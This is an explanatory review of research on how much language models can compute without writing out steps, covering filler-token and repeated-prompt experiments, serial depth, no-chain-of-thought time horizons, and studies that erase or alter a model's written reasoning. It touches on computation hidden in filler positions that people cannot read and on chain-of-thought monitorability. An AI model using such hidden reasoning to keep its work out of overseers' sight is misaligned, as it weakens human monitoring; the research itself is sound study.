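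In an ordinary prompt, only the last few positions before the answer can attend to the whole problem. Adding filler text after the problem gives the model more such positions but no more layers, so it can do more computation in parallel but no more serial steps. If a model solves a problem only with filler, its layers were sufficient for the chain of operations, given enough positions.

| Model | Problem stated once | Problem stated ten times | Counting to 100 as filler |
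|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0% | 54.7% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 60.3% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 42.7% | 42.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.3% | 36.7% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 17.2% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.2% | 15.5% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7% | 13.5% | 14.2% |
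| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.3% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.8% | 10.3% |

The scores appear to come from 600 of the 3,000 problems, so differences of a point or two may be noise, but the gains at the top of the table are far larger. The stronger Claude and Gemini models therefore failed some problems because they had too few positions to work in, even though they had enough layers to solve them.

Most of the benefit comes from a small amount of extra text. In a longer series of tests, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 46.2 percent with one copy of the problem to 55.1 percent with two and 58.5 percent with three. It peaked at 60.4 percent with ten copies and stayed close to that with 40. Accuracy was 58.7 percent with filler numbers up to 100, but only 55.5 percent with numbers up to 1,000.

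The models at the bottom of the table gained nothing, perhaps because they had not learned to use the extra positions. Their results therefore do not show that they had run out of layers. Greenblatt suggests that models start to benefit from repeated questions at a fairly sharp threshold of ability, while the benefit from filler grows more smoothly.

### Whether the prompt itself explains the gain

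Language models are sensitive to the wording of a prompt, so the extra text might work for reasons that have nothing to do with computation. A note about extra space to process the problem could, for example, suggest to the model that the answer matters. Greenblatt checked this with Opus 4.5 on a second set of 907 mostly easy competition problems, using the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
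|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% |
| Filler, with a note explaining its purpose | 51.1% |
| Filler, without the note | 50.4% |
| Filler, described in the note as "distractor tokens" | 51.1% |
| The note, but no filler | 45.8% |

Only adding filler made a real difference, and the filler's content hardly mattered. Accuracy rose to 50 percent with rows of dots and 51 percent with Latin dummy text. But Greenblatt ran these checks on only one model, and on the competition problems, not the nested expressions.

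Counting lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the expressions by more than 21 percentage points, a bigger change than filler produced in any other model, so filler does not always help. The same kind of filler raised its score on the competition problems from 46.1 to 53.3 percent, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with it on both tasks. A long row of numbers after an arithmetic problem may have interfered with the model's calculation, but Greenblatt does not establish the cause.

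Repeating the question may also help in a way that filler does not. A model first processes each number without access to the later parts of the expression, but on a second reading it can interpret each number in light of the whole expression. This could explain why GPT-5.2 gained eight points from repetition but almost nothing from counting.

Commenters on Greenblatt's post offered other explanations. One was that the extra positions let a model make several attempts and benefit from the best one. Another was that it is hard to keep several quantities apart in a single position, so spreading them out helps. Both involve parallel work, so they would fit the view that filler allows more parallel computation rather than more sequential steps.

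### Small models that had to be taught to use filler

Earlier models could not use filler this way. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did no better on common question-answering and mathematics tests with filler than without it. They then built a task in which filler ought to help, to find out whether transformers could ever use it.

The task gives the model a list of short digit strings and asks whether any three of them add up to zero in every place, counting only the last digit of each sum. With 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes: the first digits of the last three are 1, 7 and 2, which add up to 10, and the second digits are 0, 3 and 7, which also add up to 10. A list of 12 strings contains 220 possible triples. Attention relates positions in pairs, so checking triples is difficult for a small network that must answer at once.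 With dots between the list and the answer, the network can divide up the work:

1. At each dot, one layer adds up a different pair of strings.
2. The next layer looks for a third string that brings that sum to zero.
3. At the answer position, the model checks whether any of the dots found one.

A four-layer model with 34 million parameters, trained from scratch on lists of 12 three-digit strings, got every answer right with dots. Without them it scored 66 percent, close to guessing, although Pfau and colleagues trained it for five times as many steps. On lists of six strings, models could learn the task with or without dots. This network needed the dots only when the problem was too large to solve without the extra positions they provided.

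To learn to use the dots, models needed training in which half of the examples had dots and the other half had written steps listing the sums of pairs. These steps do not depend on one another, so the models could transfer the same procedure to the dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained models on examples with dots alone, all three runs stayed at about 71 percent on lists of 14 strings, no better than models without dots. When they used written steps that depended on earlier results, as in most human reasoning, the models in eight of nine runs learned nothing they could use with dots.

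Pfau and colleagues concluded that the large models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, although they expected this to change if training data contained enough examples of parallel working. They also expected integer addition to be too simple for filler to help large models. Greenblatt found otherwise on both points. The earliest model to gain measurably from repeated questions was Claude Opus 3, released in 2024, and the gains were generally larger on arithmetic than on the competition problems. Researchers do not know how the larger models learned the skill, though they apparently acquired it through general training and not from exercises with filler.

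### What happens at the filler positions

Filler can help even when each operation needs the result of the one before, so that none can be done in parallel. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave open models systems of equations with two-letter variables. One problem includes `ab = 51` and `da = 2ab − 21` and asks for `3da − 79`. The solution goes from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and 164. DeepSeek V3 solved 31 percent of such problems directly and 61 percent with filler. Kimi K2 rose from 18 to 36 percent.

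To see how this works, Brauer and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens. It takes the step that turns a model's last vector into probabilities for the next token and applies it to vectors from earlier layers, which often reveals what value the model is holding there. They compared 500 problems in DeepSeek V3 under three conditions:

- With no filler, the values in the chain appear at the answer position, with the starting value in earlier layers and the result in later ones.
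- With 25 dots, the same values appear in the same order of layers but are spread across the dots.
- With written steps, each value appears just before the model writes it.

The model therefore seems to use filler to spread out the calculation it would otherwise do at the answer position, rather than to work through the chain from dot to dot as it does with written steps. One would expect this if filler adds no serial depth. However, Brauer and colleagues describe the comparison as a visual summary of a single task and do not claim that the two methods of calculation differ in kind.

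A second experiment tested whether the model uses what it stores at the dots. Brauer and colleagues paired problems that had the same arithmetic but a different value in the middle of the chain, then replaced the stored vectors at one problem's dots with those from the other. The answer changed in 35 percent of cases. It switched to the other problem's answer in only 6 percent, so the replacement mostly disrupted the calculation instead of redirecting it. But the other problem's answer did rise, on average, from about 236th to 15th place in the model's ranking of possible tokens.

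Filler placed before the question did not help on any of Brauer and colleagues' tasks. The model cannot attend to the question from those positions, so it cannot use them to work on the answer. The result also counts against the idea that a longer prompt by itself improves a model's answers.

DeepSeek V3 gained almost nothing on Greenblatt's expressions, despite its gains on the equations. This may be because the published example of the equations multiplies only by 2 and 3, while Greenblatt's expressions require exact products and quotients of larger numbers. Extra positions may help a model keep track of a chain without making it better at the individual operations. Differences in the model versions or prompts could also explain the results.

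People cannot read a calculation from a row of dots, but researchers can sometimes decode the hidden values from the model's internal vectors. On equations that DeepSeek V3 solved, Brauer and colleagues found the middle value of the chain among the top two numbers decoded from the filler positions 82 percent of the time. Outsiders do not have access to these vectors for closed models.

### Word problems with more steps

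If serial depth matters at ordinary lengths, accuracy without written steps should fall as problems require more operations in a row. Kurtulush looked for this pattern in GSM8K, the set of school word problems, by grouping 800 of them according to the number of calculations in their solutions. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-32B, a model with 64 layers:

| Calculations | Problems | Direct answer | With written steps |
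|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 444 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 294 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1% | 92.9% |

When problems required four to six calculations instead of two or three, direct accuracy fell to a third of its earlier level, while accuracy with written steps hardly changed. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, direct accuracy fell from 45.5 to 15.4 percent as the number of equations increased, while accuracy with written steps fell from 88.3 to 82.7 percent. The models also wrote more on MATH problems with more equations, averaging 558 tokens for problems with one equation and 839 for those with seven or more.

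Memorization does not seem to explain the gap. Kurtulush repeated the test with new names and numbers in the word problems. Qwen-2.5-32B's direct score fell from 39.9 to 30.4 percent, and its score with written steps fell from 93.8 to 90.1 percent, so the gap widened slightly.

Kurtulush sees the decline as a sign of a bottleneck in the architecture. The data fit that explanation, but they also fit others. Problems with more calculations tend to have longer texts, larger numbers and more chances to misread a relationship. The number of calculations is also only a rough guide to serial depth, because a solution with six calculations may include several that could run in parallel. The last row of the table covers only 14 problems, and the model answered one of them correctly without steps. As Kurtulush acknowledges, a written solution gives the model both a place to record results and much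 more computing time, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

A network with 64 layers also has more than enough layers for four to six rounds of simple arithmetic. Training appears to explain much of the difference. For example, Deng and colleagues improved Mistral 7B's direct answers to these word problems by gradually removing written steps during training, without adding layers. Kurtulush tested only three open models, all released in 2024, and newer models do far better. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, from September 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directly solved 97 percent of the 1,205 problems in GSM1k, a newer set modelled on GSM8K.

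### Measuring direct answers in human minutes

Scores on separate tests do not show how quickly direct answering is improving in general, because models soon get nearly everything right on the easier ones. Researchers have therefore borrowed a measure from work on AI agents, the time horizon. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The method fits a curve to the model's results:

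P(correct) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a question, h is the time horizon, and β determines how quickly accuracy falls as t increases. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, describes a joint project of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and several other groups. The project applied the measure to 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). The 43 sets of questions covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and other subjects, and the prompts and output limits prevented the models from writing any reasoning before they answered. Some of the human times came from recorded data and small trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest.

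GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Across all the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 167 to 691 days. When models can reason in writing, the horizon on software tasks has grown about twice as fast. Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to written reasoning, which has driven most progress since GPT-4. They projected direct-answer horizons of about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

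GPT-6 Astra reached that range in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon between eight minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. It also cites a 30-minute estimate for mathematics alone from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. At its lowest reasoning setting, Astra's reported count of hidden reasoning tokens was zero.

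The range is wide because there were too few hard questions. Astra got at least 98 percent right on ten of the 37 sets, and fitting the curve to all the short-answer questions gave an implausible horizon of two and a half hours. The testers therefore added ten imaginary sets of questions that would take people between two and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would get all of them wrong. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Other choices of imaginary questions gave typical estimates from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. One commenter objected that the assumption has little evidence behind it, and the testers agreed that the method is a serious limitation.

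Answering directly, Astra got all 500 problems right in an arithmetic set. It also got every problem right in a set of 1,000 that required up to ten lookups in a row, where each result determines the next place to look. On 897 competition problems that apparently come from Greenblatt's set, it scored 77 percent, compared with 45 percent for Opus 4.5 on the full set. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 as filler after each problem raised Astra's accuracy by another 12 points. On a set of questions about strategic deception, however, adding the numbers from 1 to 10 lowered its accuracy by 14 points.

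Both training and architecture may have contributed to this progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without written steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes also help. Kahn reports that Astra loops some of its layers, which would add serial depth, whereas filler does not. If so, Astra's results are not a clean test of what an ordinary transformer with the same number of layers could do.

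### Why human minutes are not serial depth

A person does one step of a problem at a time, so the time they take reflects the total amount of work, not its serial depth. Adding 1,000 numbers with a calculator might take someone an hour, while following ten lookups in a small table might take a minute. A network can do the addition in ten rounds, and it also needs ten rounds for the lookups if there is no shortcut, so the two tasks have the same serial depth.

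Ward and colleagues also allowed people to use a calculator as well as pen and paper. A nested expression that is difficult for a model may count as less than a minute of human work because the person only has to type it in. Factual questions can take people a long time for reasons unrelated to calculation.

Astra's results vary widely between subjects, although its architecture is the same throughout. Its horizon was about 24 minutes on the competition problems but 15 seconds on KenKen, a puzzle in which the player fills a grid with digits that satisfy arithmetic clues. A single limit on serial depth would not obviously explain this difference. Solving a KenKen grid usually involves trying possibilities and rejecting them, and Astra may have had less useful practice at doing this without writing.

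The horizon can also grow while the number of layers stays fixed. Greenblatt estimated that stating each competition problem five times made the horizon about 1.3 times as long in models that benefited from repetition. A horizon that doubles every 373 days would have grown roughly elevenfold between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and September 2026. Yet according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Most of the increase must have come from better use of the available layers, greater width, or knowledge that saves the model some of the work.

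Ward and colleagues also use a second scale that does not rely on human times. They gave an older reasoning model, o3-mini, eight attempts at each question and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. On this scale, GPT-5.5 could directly answer questions for which o3-mini needed about 1,500 tokens, and the figure doubled every 437 days. The token count is closer to a count of written steps, but it does not measure how many of those steps had to be done in sequence.

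## Erasing or altering the steps a model has written

Some experiments let a model write its steps as usual, whereas tests of direct answers prevent it from writing any. The experimenter then deletes the chain of thought, cuts it short or changes a number in it, and has the model answer from what remains. If the answer changes, the model was probably relying on the text. If the answer stays the same, the model either reached it some other way or restored the missing or altered steps.

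The effect of an edit depends on whether the model can keep writing before it answers. A model can rewrite a damaged step if it has room to continue; otherwise, it has only the forward passes that produce the answer to make up for the lost text.

### Using the steps and needing them

A changed answer suggests the model used its steps this time, but doesn't show that it needed them. Someone who copies a subtotal from paper will carry over any error in it, even if they could have worked out the subtotal in their head. The small transformers trained on group products behaved this way even for addition modulo 60, which does not require written steps.

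A correct answer after the whole chain is erased is more conclusive than a wrong one, because it shows that the model did not need the chain for that problem. If only one step was made wrong, a correct answer is much weaker evidence, since the model still had the other steps.

### Sums of two to sixteen numbers

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried several of these edits on a model with 175 billion parameters. They cut chains short, inserted mistakes, reworded the text or replaced it with dots. The chain changed the model's answer more than 60 percent of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of mostly school-level science questions.

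Lanham and colleagues also used sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, each with two or three digits, to control difficulty. For 95 + 86 + 98 + 42 + 16 + 63 + 58 + 34, the model added the numbers in pairs to get 181, 140, 79 and 92, then gave the total, 492. They compared each model's answers with and without the written steps, rather than editing the steps. The two answers agreed more often on easier sums and in larger models. They concluded that larger models rely less on their written steps, especially when the task is easy.

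This comparison mostly measures what a model can do without steps. Two wrong answers to a long sum will rarely match, so when the answers with and without steps agree, both are usually right. The model may still read its subtotals when it has written them.

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the addition test on three sizes of Llama 2, with 2,000 sums per setting. Steps changed the answer most often in the middle-sized model, with 13 billion parameters, for both two-digit and three-digit numbers. Harder sums therefore did not make a larger model the most reliant on steps, although three sizes may be too few to detect such a shift. For multiple-choice questions, the paper adjusted its measure of how often steps changed the answer to account for each model's preference for certain answer letters. The adjusted measure was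 closely related to accuracy (R² = 0.74), so a model that seems to ignore its steps may instead be good at the task.

### One wrong row in a long multiplication

Changing a single number gives more detailed evidence, because the experimenter can calculate the answer the model would reach if it used that number. Suppose a model is multiplying 8331 × 5015 and has written the first two rows, 41,655 and 83,310. The experimenter changes the second row to 83,410 and lets the model continue. The correct running total is 124,965, but a model that used the altered row would get 125,065.

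| What the model does | Next running total | Final answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the error | 125,065 | 41,780,065 | It takes the row from the text without checking it |
| Corrects the error openly | 124,965 | 41,779,965 | It recalculates the row and notices the difference |
| Ignores the error | 124,965 | 41,779,965 | It recalculates the row, or gets the total some other way, without comment |
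| Gives an unrelated wrong answer | Varies | Varies | The edit confuses it, or it makes a separate mistake |

None of these outcomes shows whether the model could multiply without written steps. Recalculating 8331 × 10 is easy, so a model that ignores the wrong row may still depend on the other rows. A model that copies the error might have given the right product if asked for it directly.

In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to write out four-digit multiplications with every digit and carry. They then changed one number in each of 9,999 written solutions, deleted everything after it and let the model finish. In 7,383 cases (74 percent), the result was exactly what the changed number implied. For example, the model had correctly written 8493 × 7 = 59,451, but when the researchers changed the first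 carry from 2 to 4, it wrote 59,471.

In the largest group of exceptions, 1,291 cases, the model took a shortcut, usually when multiplying by 0 or 1. In one chain, the researchers changed a carry within 7967 × 1000 from 0 to 9. The next digit changed as expected, but the model still gave the correct result for the row, apparently by copying 7967 and appending zeros. In another 767 cases, the model made a mistake when adding up the rows.

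The 74 percent figure covers very different kinds of edits. Some changed the final product at the end of the chain, which the model then only had to repeat. Others changed an early carry, whose effect had to pass through several later steps.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that written steps are essential for this kind of problem, partly because the same model failed on larger numbers when they trained it on answers alone. But GPT-2 Small succeeded in multiplying nine-digit numbers after training gradually removed the steps, which contradicts their conclusion. The edits show that a model trained to write steps usually calculates with the numbers it has written, but not that a model must write steps to multiply.

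### Planted errors in word problems

General-purpose models do not always copy an error. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took chains that had led to correct answers, altered one step, deleted the rest and let the model continue. These are the shares of cases in which a changed number led to a wrong final answer:

| Model | GSM8K word problems | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
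| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | About 12% | About 78% |

The size of the error hardly mattered. Adding 1 to a number had about the same effect as more than doubling it. Jia and Mu attribute the gap between the two tasks to difficulty, arguing that a model follows its written steps more closely as it nears the limit of its ability. The kind of edit also made a large difference on the arithmetic problems. Statements in words, such as a confident claim that a wrong answer was correct, misled Gemma in only 18.6 percent of cases. A wrong number does more harm on these problems, presumably because the next operation takes it as input.

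On GSM8K, Jia and Mu classed 94.5 percent of Gemma's continuations as ignoring the error and 1.6 percent as correcting it openly. That division is unreliable because an AI model did most of the sorting and, depending on its instructions, classed between 4 and 89 percent of the non-copying cases across all the tasks as "ignored". The share of wrong answers did not depend on those instructions.

Gemma may still have needed written steps to solve the word problems, even if it ignored errors at a high rate, because it could write more steps after each edit. In Kurtulush's tests, Qwen-2.5-32B, a larger model, solved only about 40 percent of GSM8K problems without written steps.

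Newer and larger models usually recover. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to each of 100 GSM8K problems, either correct or with one false equation. Six of the models scored as follows:

| Model | Accuracy after a correct beginning | Accuracy after a false equation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
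| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

In one problem, the false equation was 42 + 14 = 54. GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another, the false equation was 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash labeled it a typo and replaced the 89 with 33. Mistral Large also recalculated the value but did not mention the mistake. An error like 40 − 7 = 89 is easy to catch, and the models had not written these beginnings themselves, so they may have been less likely to rely on them.

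### Reasoning models and the effect of unusual text

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before a separate reply, so they have two chances to recover from an error. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the chain and let the model finish both parts. Three DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters openly corrected the error in fewer than 6 percent of GSM8K problems. In 55 to 78 percent, the chain ended with a wrong answer but the reply was correct. In one case, the chain ended with $20 and the reply gave the correct $18. Qwen3-4B corrected the error in its chain more often, in 42.7 percent of GSM8K problems and 81.9 percent of harder competition problems.

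Phan and colleagues call the silent recoveries "hidden self-correction". The simplest alternative explanation is that the model ignores its chain and solves the problem again in the reply, which also has room for written steps. They tested this by hiding the question, and separately by making the reply begin with "Based on my thinking above". The models still recovered in some cases, so they were probably not ignoring the chain entirely. But neither test stopped the models from writing new steps in the reply.

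The same models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. When the R1 models reached a wrong conclusion on GSM8K without any interference, the reply was correct in about 7 to 11 percent of cases, according to the rates Phan and colleagues report. This must be partly because models make their own mistakes on problems they find difficult. But a planted error may also stand out more than a natural one, so results from edited chains may not carry over to ordinary use.

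An edit can also lower accuracy without introducing an error. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the chains of nine open reasoning models at five points and let each model continue from the altered text. The models usually recovered from false steps, random characters and passages from Wikipedia, though early edits did more damage and recovery could more than triple the length of the chain. But rewording the chain without changing its meaning lowered accuracy. The reworded text contained fewer phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", which seem to prompt a model to look for mistakes. A fall in accuracy after an edit may therefore result from unfamiliar text rather than the loss of an intermediate result.

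### Erasing the whole chain

He and colleagues removed all the steps and forced an immediate answer, so the model could not write new ones. In one test, they put the A5 problem into words for Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, representing each of the 60 group elements as an orientation of an object. The prompt gave the starting orientation, a list of rotations and a table of what each rotation does to every orientation, and the model had to name the final orientation.

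With its chain, Qwen3-32B was right 62 percent of the time for four rotations and 29 percent for eight. No model scored above 3 percent at any length, which is close to chance, when the chain was replaced with filler or left out.

As with the small transformers, this drop is not evidence that the task requires written steps. Scores without a chain were just as low for addition modulo 60 and for A4×Z5, and small four-layer transformers could track about 30 elements directly, far more than the four rotations used here. The Qwen3 models had apparently never learned to do these lookups without writing.

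The written steps were not very reliable either. When Qwen3-32B could write up to 2,048 tokens, its accuracy fell to 7.5 percent for 12 rotations, although writing down 12 orientations takes far fewer tokens. He et al. connect the decline to their theorem that a chain of bounded length eventually becomes too short. At these lengths, misreading the tables or wordy reasoning seem more likely causes.

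They also erased the chains of four open reasoning models on competition mathematics. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. On two sets from the AIME, a harder American competition, Qwen3-32B lost 82 and 69 points. Without their chains, the models still solved 13 to 33 percent of MATH-500, and the largest model solved the most. They evidently did not need written steps for those problems. The experiment does not show whether the remaining problems require written steps or the models have just not learned to solve them directly.

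### When the chain already contains the answer

The position of an edit affects the result because the answer often appears before the chain of thought ends. Lanham and colleagues found that their model almost always gave its final answer in the last steps. A fully reworded chain would have included that answer, so they reworded only the beginning and let the model write the rest.

He and colleagues measured the effect by keeping only the first part of each chain. For Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME, accuracy closely followed the share of problems whose answer had already appeared:

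| Part of the chain kept | Answer already in the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15.8% | 13.3% |
| 50% | 38.3% | 33.3% |
| 75% | 68.3% | 60.0% |

A model that still answers correctly after the last quarter of its chain of thought is erased may just be copying the answer from the text that remains. An experimenter who doesn't check for this could wrongly conclude that the later steps were unnecessary, or that the model had finished the calculation internally.

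Putting the sentences of a chain in random order changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points on any model or benchmark, again because the sentence that states the answer stays intact. The order of the steps may still have mattered when the model first wrote them.

Shuffling individual tokens was as harmful as erasing the chain, although the answer still appeared somewhere in 33 to 45 percent of the shuffled texts. He and colleagues argue that the model would have to put the tokens back in order, which is serial work. But shuffling also destroys information about which digits belonged together and which number was the conclusion, and the model could not reliably recover it from the shuffled text alone, however much it calculated.
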